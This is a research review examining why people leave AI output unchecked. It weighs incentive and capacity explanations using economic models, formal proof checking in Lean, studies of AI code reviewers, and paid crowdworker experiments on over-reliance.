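An employer who wants people to check AI output has to be able to tell whether they did. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, classify tasks by two properties that affect this. Editability is how easily a person can edit an AI's output to reach the desired quality. Verifiability is how well a non-expert, such as the person's manager, can judge the quality without that person's help.

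| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to edit** | Customer service, writing | Advice to entrepreneurs, financial modelling |
| **Hard to edit** | Software maintenance, art | New software features, mathematical proofs |

Both properties affect whether people accept an AI's answer. When output is easy to edit, correcting a suspected error takes less effort. When it is easy to verify, a person who lets an error through is more likely to face consequences for it. The reason to check should therefore be weakest when output is hard both to edit and to verify. A task's place in the table can also change. Fahn and Li use mathematics as their clearest example of easy verification, because software such as Lean can check a formal proof.

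Wu and Sundararajan then model a manager who sees whether the work turned out well but not how much effort went into it. The AI's output succeeds with probability π₀ if the worker adds no effort and π₁ if the worker does, and the effort costs c. The manager can pay only for a good outcome, and the smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is

bonus = c / (π₁ − π₀)

If c is 1, π₁ is 0.8 and π₀ is 0.4, the bonus has to be 2.5. The manager pays it 80% of the time, so it costs 2 on average. If a better AI raises π₀ to 0.6, the bonus has to double to 5 and costs 4 on average, while the worker's effort raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points instead of 40. Paying for effort then makes sense for the manager only if a good outcome is worth at least 20 more than a bad one, compared with 5 before.

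This gives a precise meaning to Fahn and Li's remark that AI makes production cheaper and motivation more expensive. With the better AI, the effort is worth its cost whenever a good outcome is worth at least 5 more than a bad one, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. But if the difference is between 5 and 20, the manager still does better to accept the AI's output as it is, because most of any bonus would reward successes that the AI would have delivered anyway. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the kinds of jobs firms create.

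*Incentives for Digital Twins* is mainly about a worker who can train an AI copy of themselves, for example by rating its output. Wu and Sundararajan find that a worker who thinks ahead will often hold back, even when the training itself takes no effort. In their model, workers earn more when their job takes a lot of effort and the manager can't easily infer that effort, so training that makes the job much easier reduces their bargaining power. Workers are most willing to train the AI on tasks that are easy to verify and hard to edit. If the stakes are low, they hold back even on those tasks, because the manager might replace them with the copy.

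Under the codifier's curse, an expert gains nothing by refusing to correct an AI, because another expert would do it for the fee. Refusing is more effective when the AI copies one particular person, so the most skilled checkers may have a reason not to share what they notice. The result is theoretical, and *Incentives for Digital Twins* has no data on whether workers behave this way.

### People who cannot recognise the error

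The main objection to the incentive view is that a reason to check doesn't help someone who can't recognise a mistake. Camerer and Hogarth's review found the same limit on the effect of pay. The evidence behind Wu and Sundararajan's table includes a study of entrepreneurs who received business advice from an AI. The more skilled entrepreneurs improved, while the less skilled did worse than before. Entrepreneurs usually bear much of the loss from following bad advice, so a lack of personal stakes is unlikely to explain the decline.

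The deferral rule leaves this out because it compares accepting an answer with working it out from scratch. Checking is a third option, and the same reasoning gives its value to the person who does it:

value of a check = (1 − P_AI) × d × (P_H × stakes − λ)

Here d is the share of the AI's errors that the person catches, and the last bracket is the gain from redoing the task after catching an error. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person catches half its errors, and the other values are the same as before, a check is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 1) = 1.05. If the person catches no errors, a check is worth nothing, however high the stakes. If the person catches half but bears only a fifth of the stakes, it is worth 0.09. Skill and stakes are multiplied together, so people will stop checking if either is very low.

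A lack of ability and a lack of reward are also easy to confuse in practice. Huang and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small differences in checking ability can lead to sharply different behaviour. Suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort and that two workers each bear the full loss from any errors they miss. One would catch 50% of the AI's errors and the other 45%. The check is worth 1.05 units to the first worker, who does it and catches half of the errors, but only about 0.95 to the second, who skips it and catches none. Their manager might conclude that the second worker is incompetent, even though both would check and catch nearly the same share of errors if the stakes were slightly higher.

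Supporters of the incentive view can also reply that firms choose how much to spend on skill and staffing, just as they do on reviewers' hours. The missing junior loop is an example. Gan cites evidence that firms advertising for staff to integrate generative AI cut junior employment by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Such a firm is in a similar position to the worker who forwards an unchecked report. It keeps the savings, but much of the later shortage of good checkers will fall on other employers, who might have hired those juniors once they had learned the job.

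This reply could be used to explain every unchecked document, because over a long enough period almost any shortage of skill looks like someone's decision not to pay for it. The incentive view is useful only if it identifies who could have paid, and by when. If the employer could have bought the missing skill or time for less than the total cost of the errors, but didn't because others bore most of that cost, then the reviewer's lack of capacity resulted from the employer's lack of incentive. If no training or hiring would have made the error visible in time, higher stakes for the employer would not have helped.

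## The view that human checking need not be the limit

People who hold the capacity view or the incentive view assume that a person has to do the checking. A third group questions this, arguing that models make fewer mistakes than they used to, that people can judge many outputs at a glance or with a quick test, and that software can check much of the rest.

Each check is worth less when the AI makes fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, checking an AI that was right 70% of the time was worth 1.05, just above the 1 unit of effort it took. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the same check is worth 0.03 × 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 1), or about 0.1. Even someone who bears every consequence of an error would be right to skip it, and the stakes would have to rise from 10 to about 85 before the check was worth the effort. So some output goes unchecked because checking it would waste time, not because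 people lack the ability or incentive to check it. But a person can only use this reasoning if they know that the AI is right 97% of the time on the task at hand, and somebody has to do enough checking to find that out.

### Which outputs are cheap to check

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist. The rows would list properties, such as accurate facts or consistent logic, and the columns would show which models had confirmed them. Programmers already ask LLMs to write tests along with programs, and mathematicians run AI proofs through a proof checker. Cunningham expects similar checks to spread to tax returns, which a model could compare with each tax rule, and to legal memos, whose citations it could look up.

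How hard it is to check an output depends on the exact question. It is much easier to find out whether a program passes a particular test than whether it does everything its specification requires. A computer can quickly check a proof in a formal language, while a proof written for human readers needs an expert to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of its written attempts at ten research problems as hard to establish without expert review.

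Cunningham expects LLM checking to help most where checking takes a lot of effort. That is plausible when the effort goes into reading, as with a long legal memo. But *LLM verification* also lists medical research as hard to check, and a model can't supply a missing trial, however quickly it reads the paper. Checking a medical finding, like checking the biologists' untested proteins, may require evidence from outside the text.

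Where machines can check, cheap ideas and cheap checks make each other more valuable. Cunningham compares them to two friends, one full of ideas and the other good at telling which ideas are good, and uses a search model from economics to show why the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts. A person has n ideas of unknown value and can pay c to learn the value of any one of them. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea turns out to be worth at least σ, the value at which one more check would gain, on average, exactly what it costs. If the ideas run out first, the person takes the best one. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives

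σ = 1 − √(2c)

expected gain = σ − σ^(n+1) / (n + 1)

| Cost of one check | Expected gain with one idea | Expected gain with ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

When a check costs 0.32, nine extra ideas add 0.02, because the cost of checking them cancels most of the benefit. When a check costs 0.02, they add 0.31. Making ideas easier to generate therefore helps little if someone still has to check them by hand.

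By Gan's formula, if software handled four-fifths of the checking, the overloaded reviewer would get 90% of it done instead of half. Both calculations assume that automated checks give correct results, which is safe to assume for only some of them.

### What a proof checker settles

This view is safest in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of the logic. The check is the same whoever or whatever found the steps, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. Another tool, Comparator, tests whether a submitted proof establishes the statement that somebody else set, using only the axioms they allowed.

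None of this tests whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. For example, a file might state that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define "prime" to include every odd number. The proof would then take one line, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept it. Such mistakes also occur in serious work. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an entry in the catalogue of Lean software, lists known defects in formal versions of seven famous problems. Its statement about Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of subatomic forces, is so loose that a simplified two-dimensional model would satisfy it.

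A real proof about Yang–Mills theory soon raised the same issue. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that the pure quantum version of the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version runs to 1,147 pages. A computer had checked the formal version, written in Lean, and five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross then reviewed it. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the formal proof with the written one.

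Their comparison revealed two problems. In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers don't test for. Announcements can also overstate a correct proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the result OpenAI published on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was narrower than the one it had announced.

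Formal checking still removes most of the reading. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post by the Italian IT firm noze, describes another OpenAI release in which a reader can confirm what the proofs establish by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The remaining work needs rare expertise, though. When the Yang–Mills committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, they marked every item as unassessed, and they could not promise to review every proof that other people sent them. Human capacity still limits this work, but the task is much smaller than checking more than a thousand pages line by line.

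Experts may also stop looking once they hear that a computer has checked a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen recalls proving a theorem in 2016 and leaving a stronger version open. When an AI proof of the stronger version arrived, Yuen was too busy to read it and presumed it was correct, partly because there was "supposedly" a Lean version. It was reasonable to presume that the steps of the proof were correct, but Yuen is one of the people best placed to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

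A correct proof may still not be fit for its purpose. Lean's developers accept any solution on a leaderboard for AI systems if it is correct and passes the Comparator tests, even if no one can read it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls this enormously significant in history, but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for each of its problems, and its rules require a solution to be both correct and broadly accepted because people understand it. The computer's check is enough for someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians who want to know why still have to work through the proof.

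### What spot checks miss

Most work has no formal statement to check against, so people try a model on a few examples and, if the answers are right, trust it with the rest. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, provide evidence on how far that trust is justified. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly, four times each, averaged only 86%.

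Arithmetic explains much of this drop. The five models were right about 97% of the time on average, and at that rate a model would get four unrelated questions all right about 88% of the time. The errors were only weakly related. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. A person who tries one question at random from such a group has at least a three-in-four chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a person who tries two has at least an even chance.

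Asking the same question again is of limited help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The errors are also hard to see. An AI judge found that 40% of the failures it examined were near misses, such as a count off by one, and that the model expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only about a fifth of them. A second AI judge put both figures somewhat lower.

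Spot checks are much better for estimating how often a model makes mistakes than for finding them. Suppose a batch of 100 answers contains three errors. A reviewer who reads ten answers at random will find none of them 73% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 3%, the reviewer would need to check about 99 answers and find no errors. That is a lot of work for one person, but a company could do it once for everyone who uses the model on the same task. Each user could then skip checks that aren't worth making, as long as the task and the model stayed the same.

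The exam probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, and they gave the models no tools. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On mathematical and rule-following questions, the best model had a 98% chance of getting a whole group right on every try. People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions, one per group, right, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that most people found hard.

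### When one AI checks another

A second model is useful as a checker only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If two models each get 3% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one question in 1,100. If they fail on the same questions, the second model may catch nothing.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to fail on the same questions. Among groups that at least three models got wrong, the question failed most often accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random question in the group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while few failed the other three. A second model could still help despite this overlap. Two models can be wrong in different ways, in which case the user can tell from their disagreement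 that something is wrong. A model that answers a question wrongly may also notice a flaw in another model's answer. Kelly and colleagues did not test either possibility.

People and models make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found it much easier to count objects or read text in a picture, which were among the models' weakest tasks. A person can therefore be a useful second checker even when the model is more accurate overall.

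Machine checking also works much better with an answer key. Kelly and colleagues had an LLM grade every response against a reference answer. Another model reviewed the responses marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct. This review did not cover wrong answers that the grader had passed, but comparing an answer with a known correct one is clearly easier than judging it from scratch.

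Code review usually has no answer key. In February 2025, GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code, introduced an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests, though a human maintainer still decides whether to merge them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using the AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. Users went on to review about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. In Gan's terms, if the number of items rises by 10%, the time needed for each has to fall by about 9% to keep the share checked the same.

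The extra work changed over time. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month but later fell below the level in the comparison group. Those from bots, mostly simple programs that propose routine updates, kept rising. Human pull requests also became smaller. At any given time, a human pull request that the AI had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged than one it had not, but a bot's was about 21% less likely. The AI reviewer's advantage shrank as changes got larger. These results fit the third view for small, routine changes and the capacity view for large ones, where a person still has to understand how all the parts work together. However, maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and those who expected more work may have been more eager to try it.

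Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared AI and human code review in projects with AI-generated code. Their main comparison covered pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on, 45% were merged, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with AI-only comments, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important issue such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem.

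Chowdhury and colleagues infer that poor comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but the evidence is weak. They did not measure the quality of AI comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor. A pull request that no person commented on may also be one that nobody wanted. Their concern about AI reviewers checking code from the same provider is plausible given the shared errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, but they did not test it.

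AI reviewers may also be too similar to each other. Xu and colleagues cite research on academic peer review by Baumann and colleagues, which found that AI reviewers' evaluations varied less than human ones and that authors could change their papers' scores with superficial AI rewriting. A third or fourth AI reviewer would then add less than another independent reviewer would, and writers would have a new reason to spend time on polish.

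None of these code review studies counts the errors that reached users, and a change merged quickly may still be wrong. The rate at which teams undid merged changes stayed flat as human review fell, which is more direct evidence for the third view.

### How people work when an AI judges them

Even an accurate AI judge could affect the quality of the work it receives, because people may put in a different kind of effort when no person will read the result. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested this with 208 online workers in November 2024. Each worker wrote captions for 20 pictures and earned a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The researchers told some workers that a graduate student would judge the captions and others that ChatGPT would.

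The workers who thought they were writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for the other group. They pasted text into 20% of their captions, about twice the other group's rate, which suggests they got more help from other tools. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of similar length, those written for ChatGPT were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or ChatGPT graded them.

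The adjustment for length matters a great deal. Without it, ChatGPT still gave higher scores to the captions written for people, 6.32 to 6.05 out of 9, but the human graders gave slightly higher scores to those written for ChatGPT, 5.07 to 4.97. Longer captions tend to contain more detail, so an employer who wants detail may have lost nothing, while one who wants short, careful captions would have been worse off.

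Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with three graduate students. At those prices, many employers would accept somewhat worse captions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, so the result may differ with newer models. It may also differ with employees who know the person judging them.

The bonus was the same for both groups, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. Workers also rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, regardless of pay. Those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. If that feeling is part of why people take care, an employer who replaces a human checker with an AI eases the limit on checking capacity but also removes one of the worker's reasons to get the work right.

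## Experiments that paid people to check

If people leave AI output unchecked because they aren't rewarded for checking it, they should check better when they are paid to be right. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly with people who do short online tasks for money, with mixed results. Higher pay made people clearly more careful in one experiment, but in another, a bonus worth a full hour's wages barely changed their accuracy.

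### Mazes at one cent and at fifty

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 114 people difficult mazes and an AI that suggested which exit to choose. Each correct answer paid one cent in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions at the higher rate.

Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit. The other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which made the suggestion easier to check because they could look for places where the route went through a wall. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, multiplying the pay by fifty reduced over-reliance by 0.93, and showing the route reduced it by 2.47.

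In a small exploratory test without a bonus, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the errors even more obvious by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This result doesn't show whether people are unable to check or unrewarded for it, because an aid that speeds up checking could help in either case.

The same team measured how much that effort is worth to people. They offered 76 participants a choice between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits, then adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which people had no preference. On mazes of medium difficulty, people would give up about 19 credits more for a drawn route than for written directions such as "left, left, up". A hundred credits were worth ten cents,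 so the effort saved was worth about two cents. Even a few cents can therefore be a large reward compared with the effort it has to outweigh, and the deferral rule depends on that comparison.

### Bonuses that barely changed accuracy

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with a task closer to office work. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They offered half the participants £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

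The bonus offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who received it flagged slightly more suggestions as wrong, including some that were right. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have been doing their best already, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Only one person in ten could win it, so its average value was indeed small, at 7.5 pence per participant, or less than a penny per table. People spent about 55 seconds on each table.

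Other results suggest that many of the misses had little to do with effort. Participants spent as long on the tables they got wrong as on those they got right. They caught 82% of errors such as a swapped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, all of which they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of figures that broke an accounting rule printed at the bottom of the screen. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Those who didn't know the two methods couldn't have learned them in a minute, even for a bonus. But difficulty doesn't explain why participants missed almost a fifth of errors such as swapped digits.

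Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the bonus or any demographic trait. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

The mix of tables may have inflated the sceptics' scores, though. Accuracy was based on the last seven tables, four of which contained an error, so flagging every suggestion would have scored 57% and accepting every one 43%. The sceptics also flagged more suggestions that were correct, which could do more harm than good with an AI that is wrong 3% of the time.

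Participants' attitudes had more influence than their experience of the AI's accuracy. Those who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did about as well afterwards as those who saw three right ones. The Greek teachers who overrated an algorithm might therefore need more than a few examples of its mistakes to change their minds.

A much bigger bonus also had little overall effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which a separate AI fact-checker had low confidence in its own verdict. People working without the fact-checker were right 67.3% of the time when offered no bonus and 68.9% when offered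 one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bonus may have helped with the harder sentences. On sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. These raters never saw the fact-checker's verdicts, so its mistakes only indicate which sentences were hard. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so accuracy on the remaining sentences must have fallen slightly, from about 71% to 70%.

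Other raters saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than unaided raters, and Jain and colleagues found that the bonus did not reduce this over-reliance. The bonus did make people slower, with or without the AI's help, so they apparently tried harder. But they did not become more accurate overall, as one would expect if they were limited by ability.

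Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than money did. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose almost seven points to 74.1% without any bonus. Some of that gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

The 80% target was also an odd incentive, because rating more sentences made a typical rater less likely to earn the bonus. A rater who is right two-thirds of the time has a 35% chance of reaching the target over six sentences but only an 8% chance over 30.

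Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions they probably couldn't answer themselves, about medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked. Half of them knew about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no detectable effect on their accuracy or on how far they deferred to the model. Participants spent an average of about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept them.

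To earn the bonus in this experiment, a participant had to question the model in a way that raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by ten percentage points when GPT-3.5 imitated them on other questions. Nobody did, although one person came within about a tenth of a point. The bonus did not directly reward right answers, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if people earned £6 for being right.

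Shaw and Nave paid participants for each right answer in one of the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than with no chatbot, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

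In the third experiment, 450 people earned 20 cents per correct answer and a lottery entry, according to a summary by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. Pay and feedback together improved performance, but the faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the money.

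### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues, whose model supplies the deferral rule, tried a different kind of payment. Instead of simply paying more for right answers, they offered a bonus to people who worked out the right answer themselves. In the model, this bonus, θ, exactly makes up for the effort when

θ = λ / P_H

where λ is the effort of working out the answer and P_H is the chance that the person gets it right. If the effort is 1 and the person is right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 1.25. A bigger bonus goes too far. With stakes of 10 and a bonus of 2.5, the same person would reject any AI that was right less than 90% of the time, although their own answers would be right only 80% of the time.

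In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose from 16 labels. Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80:

- **Standard pay:** 6 pence for any right answer.
- **Flat bonus:** 3 pence for any right answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen the label themselves.
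- **Targeted bonus:** 3 pence for any right answer, plus 6 pence for choosing the right label themselves, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

The researchers had picked ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. The table shows how often participants accepted the AI's answer.

| Type of photograph | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
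|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI about equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

A flat bonus of a few pence made participants accept the AI's answers much less often, but mostly on the wrong photographs. Acceptance fell by almost 44 percentage points on photographs where the AI was better and by fewer than seven where people were better. Participants on standard pay had already rejected most of the AI's answers on the photographs where people were better, so there was little over-reliance left to remove.

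Accuracy changed much less, from 64.3% under standard pay to 63.2% under the flat bonus and 65.3% under the targeted one. On the photographs where people were better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, while the flat bonus slightly lowered it. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, using a method that gives some participants more weight than others. In an ordinary comparison between two groups of 60 people, a difference would have to be about 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and the gain on those photographs was 0.25. The improvement in accuracy is therefore less certain than the drop in acceptance, which is far too large to be chance.

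The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Participants completed an average of 23.6 photographs under it, compared with 25.4 under standard pay and 26.9 under the flat bonus. Multiplying these by the accuracy rates gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with standard pay and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An employer who mainly wants to avoid errors might still prefer the targeted bonus, but one who wants the most right answers in five minutes would not.

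Some people gamed the flat bonus by choosing to label a photograph themselves and then entering the AI's answer. One participant described doing this "in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was right. People offered the flat bonus chose to label a photograph themselves and gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% under standard pay and 32% under the targeted bonus. These rates overstate the gaming because people who label more of the photographs that the AI gets right will honestly agree with it more often.

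### Making a check easier or harder

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work checking took, by requiring half of their participants to type in the correct number whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. These participants flagged fewer suggestions, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra step therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. It would still be harmful in work where a missed error does more damage than a false alarm.

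Typing one number, which takes a few seconds, changed how people checked, but the bonus did not. The extra work was certain and immediate, while people didn't know whether they would win the bonus.

Extra effort can also be useful. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), written by the chief responsible AI officer of the consulting firm Accenture, describes a trial that the firm ran with MIT. The 140 participants, all Accenture research professionals, had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output. One group saw plain text, a second saw possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third also saw highlights on text that appeared correct. These additional highlights marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative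 AI, add speed bumps*.

People with all the highlights found more errors and omissions than people with no highlights, but took longer. Those who saw only the possible errors and omissions also found more, without taking significantly longer, though with 140 people split into three groups, the trial could have missed a moderate slowdown. The researchers' MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, presents these results as evidence that some friction, meaning a deliberate obstacle to quick acceptance, improves accuracy.

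By highlighting doubtful sentences, the tool added "friction" that interrupted readers, but it also showed them where to look. The trial had no group that was interrupted without being shown where to look, so either could have caused the improvement. Participants did not seem to learn much about errors in general, since Chakraborty reports that all three groups gave similar answers when asked if they had become more aware of what to look for.

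Jain and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the AI's conclusions. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from sources were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and did not significantly beat unaided raters overall. Quotations without a verdict save raters the search but still require them to judge for themselves. The advantage of seeing only search results and quotations disappeared in the later experiment, when raters had more practice.

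### Why the results differ

The effect of a reward depends less on its size than on how much the chance of earning it rises with extra effort, as in Wu and Sundararajan's bonus formula. A few pence changed the behaviour of people labelling photographs more than an hour's pay changed the accuracy of people checking facts.

Tracing a path through a maze will almost always reveal the right exit. If it raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%, a fifty-cent reward makes the effort worth 25 cents. In the emissions task, catching one more error might raise someone's chance of reaching the top tenth and earning the £0.75 bonus by five percentage points, which is worth less than 4 pence. If the person doesn't understand the accounting rule, looking harder does not raise that chance at all.

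Paying for accuracy works only if people can turn more effort into better answers, whereas paying for effort can work on anyone, because anyone can do the rewarded action whether or not it improves their answers. The flat bonus in the photograph experiment partly rewarded effort, because participants had to click the option to work alone as well as answer correctly. They clicked it far more often but did not become more accurate. Employees at the medical-device company responded in much the same way when their employer counted queries.

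The maze experiment is good evidence of an incentive limit, because people checked the same AI on the same mazes better when they were paid more. The accounting errors look more like a capacity limit. The fact-checking results fall between the two, since bonuses may have helped on hard sentences but did not help overall. Camerer and Hogarth's review suggests, however, that a bonus that fails is weaker evidence of a capacity limit than a bonus that works is of an incentive limit.

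A trial registered in August 2026 should help separate these explanations. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one loses 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Blindly accepting the AI's answers would be profitable in every group, but average earnings per picture would fall from 12.5 cents to 8.3 and then 4.2 cents as the penalty rises.

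Most people can count objects if they have enough time, so under the incentive view they should count more of the objects themselves when the penalties for errors are higher. But because time is limited, higher penalties could also make the AI more valuable, and the researchers predict that people facing them will pay more for access to it. The registration still listed the trial as ongoing in September 2026.

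### How far crowdworkers resemble employees

Most of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In some ways they resemble employees paid by the document, and any harm from their mistakes usually falls on somebody else. But they can't let down colleagues or win a promotion, and they work on unfamiliar material for a few minutes or an hour. Beck and colleagues note that ten tables may be too few to show the effects of fatigue.

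The crowdworkers' lack of expertise probably makes inability to check look like a bigger obstacle than it is in some jobs. An accountant who specialises in emissions would catch many of the errors that the crowdworkers missed, so a bonus might have more effect on that person. But many employees also use LLMs for subjects they know little about, and the experiments represent them better.

Incentives may also look less important in these experiments than they are at work, because even participants without a bonus had some reason to be careful. Recchia and colleagues accepted only Prolific workers with an approval rate of at least 97%, so careless work can lose someone future jobs. Crowdworkers also know that the researchers may already have the right answers, whereas an employee forwarding a report often knows that nobody has them. Rewarding that employee for checking could make more difference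 than adding a bonus to an experiment, but the employer would need a way to find out who had earned the reward.

Most of these experiments also showed people AI answers they hadn't asked for. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that this is different from letting people decide when to consult a chatbot and what to ask. An employee may turn to an LLM because a deadline is close or the subject is unfamiliar, which is when checking is hardest. The Accenture trial studied professionals doing something like their normal work, but it varied the highlighting, not their pay. None of these experiments changed what employees earned for checking AI output in their own jobs.

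## Code review: overloaded reviewers or unrewarded ones?

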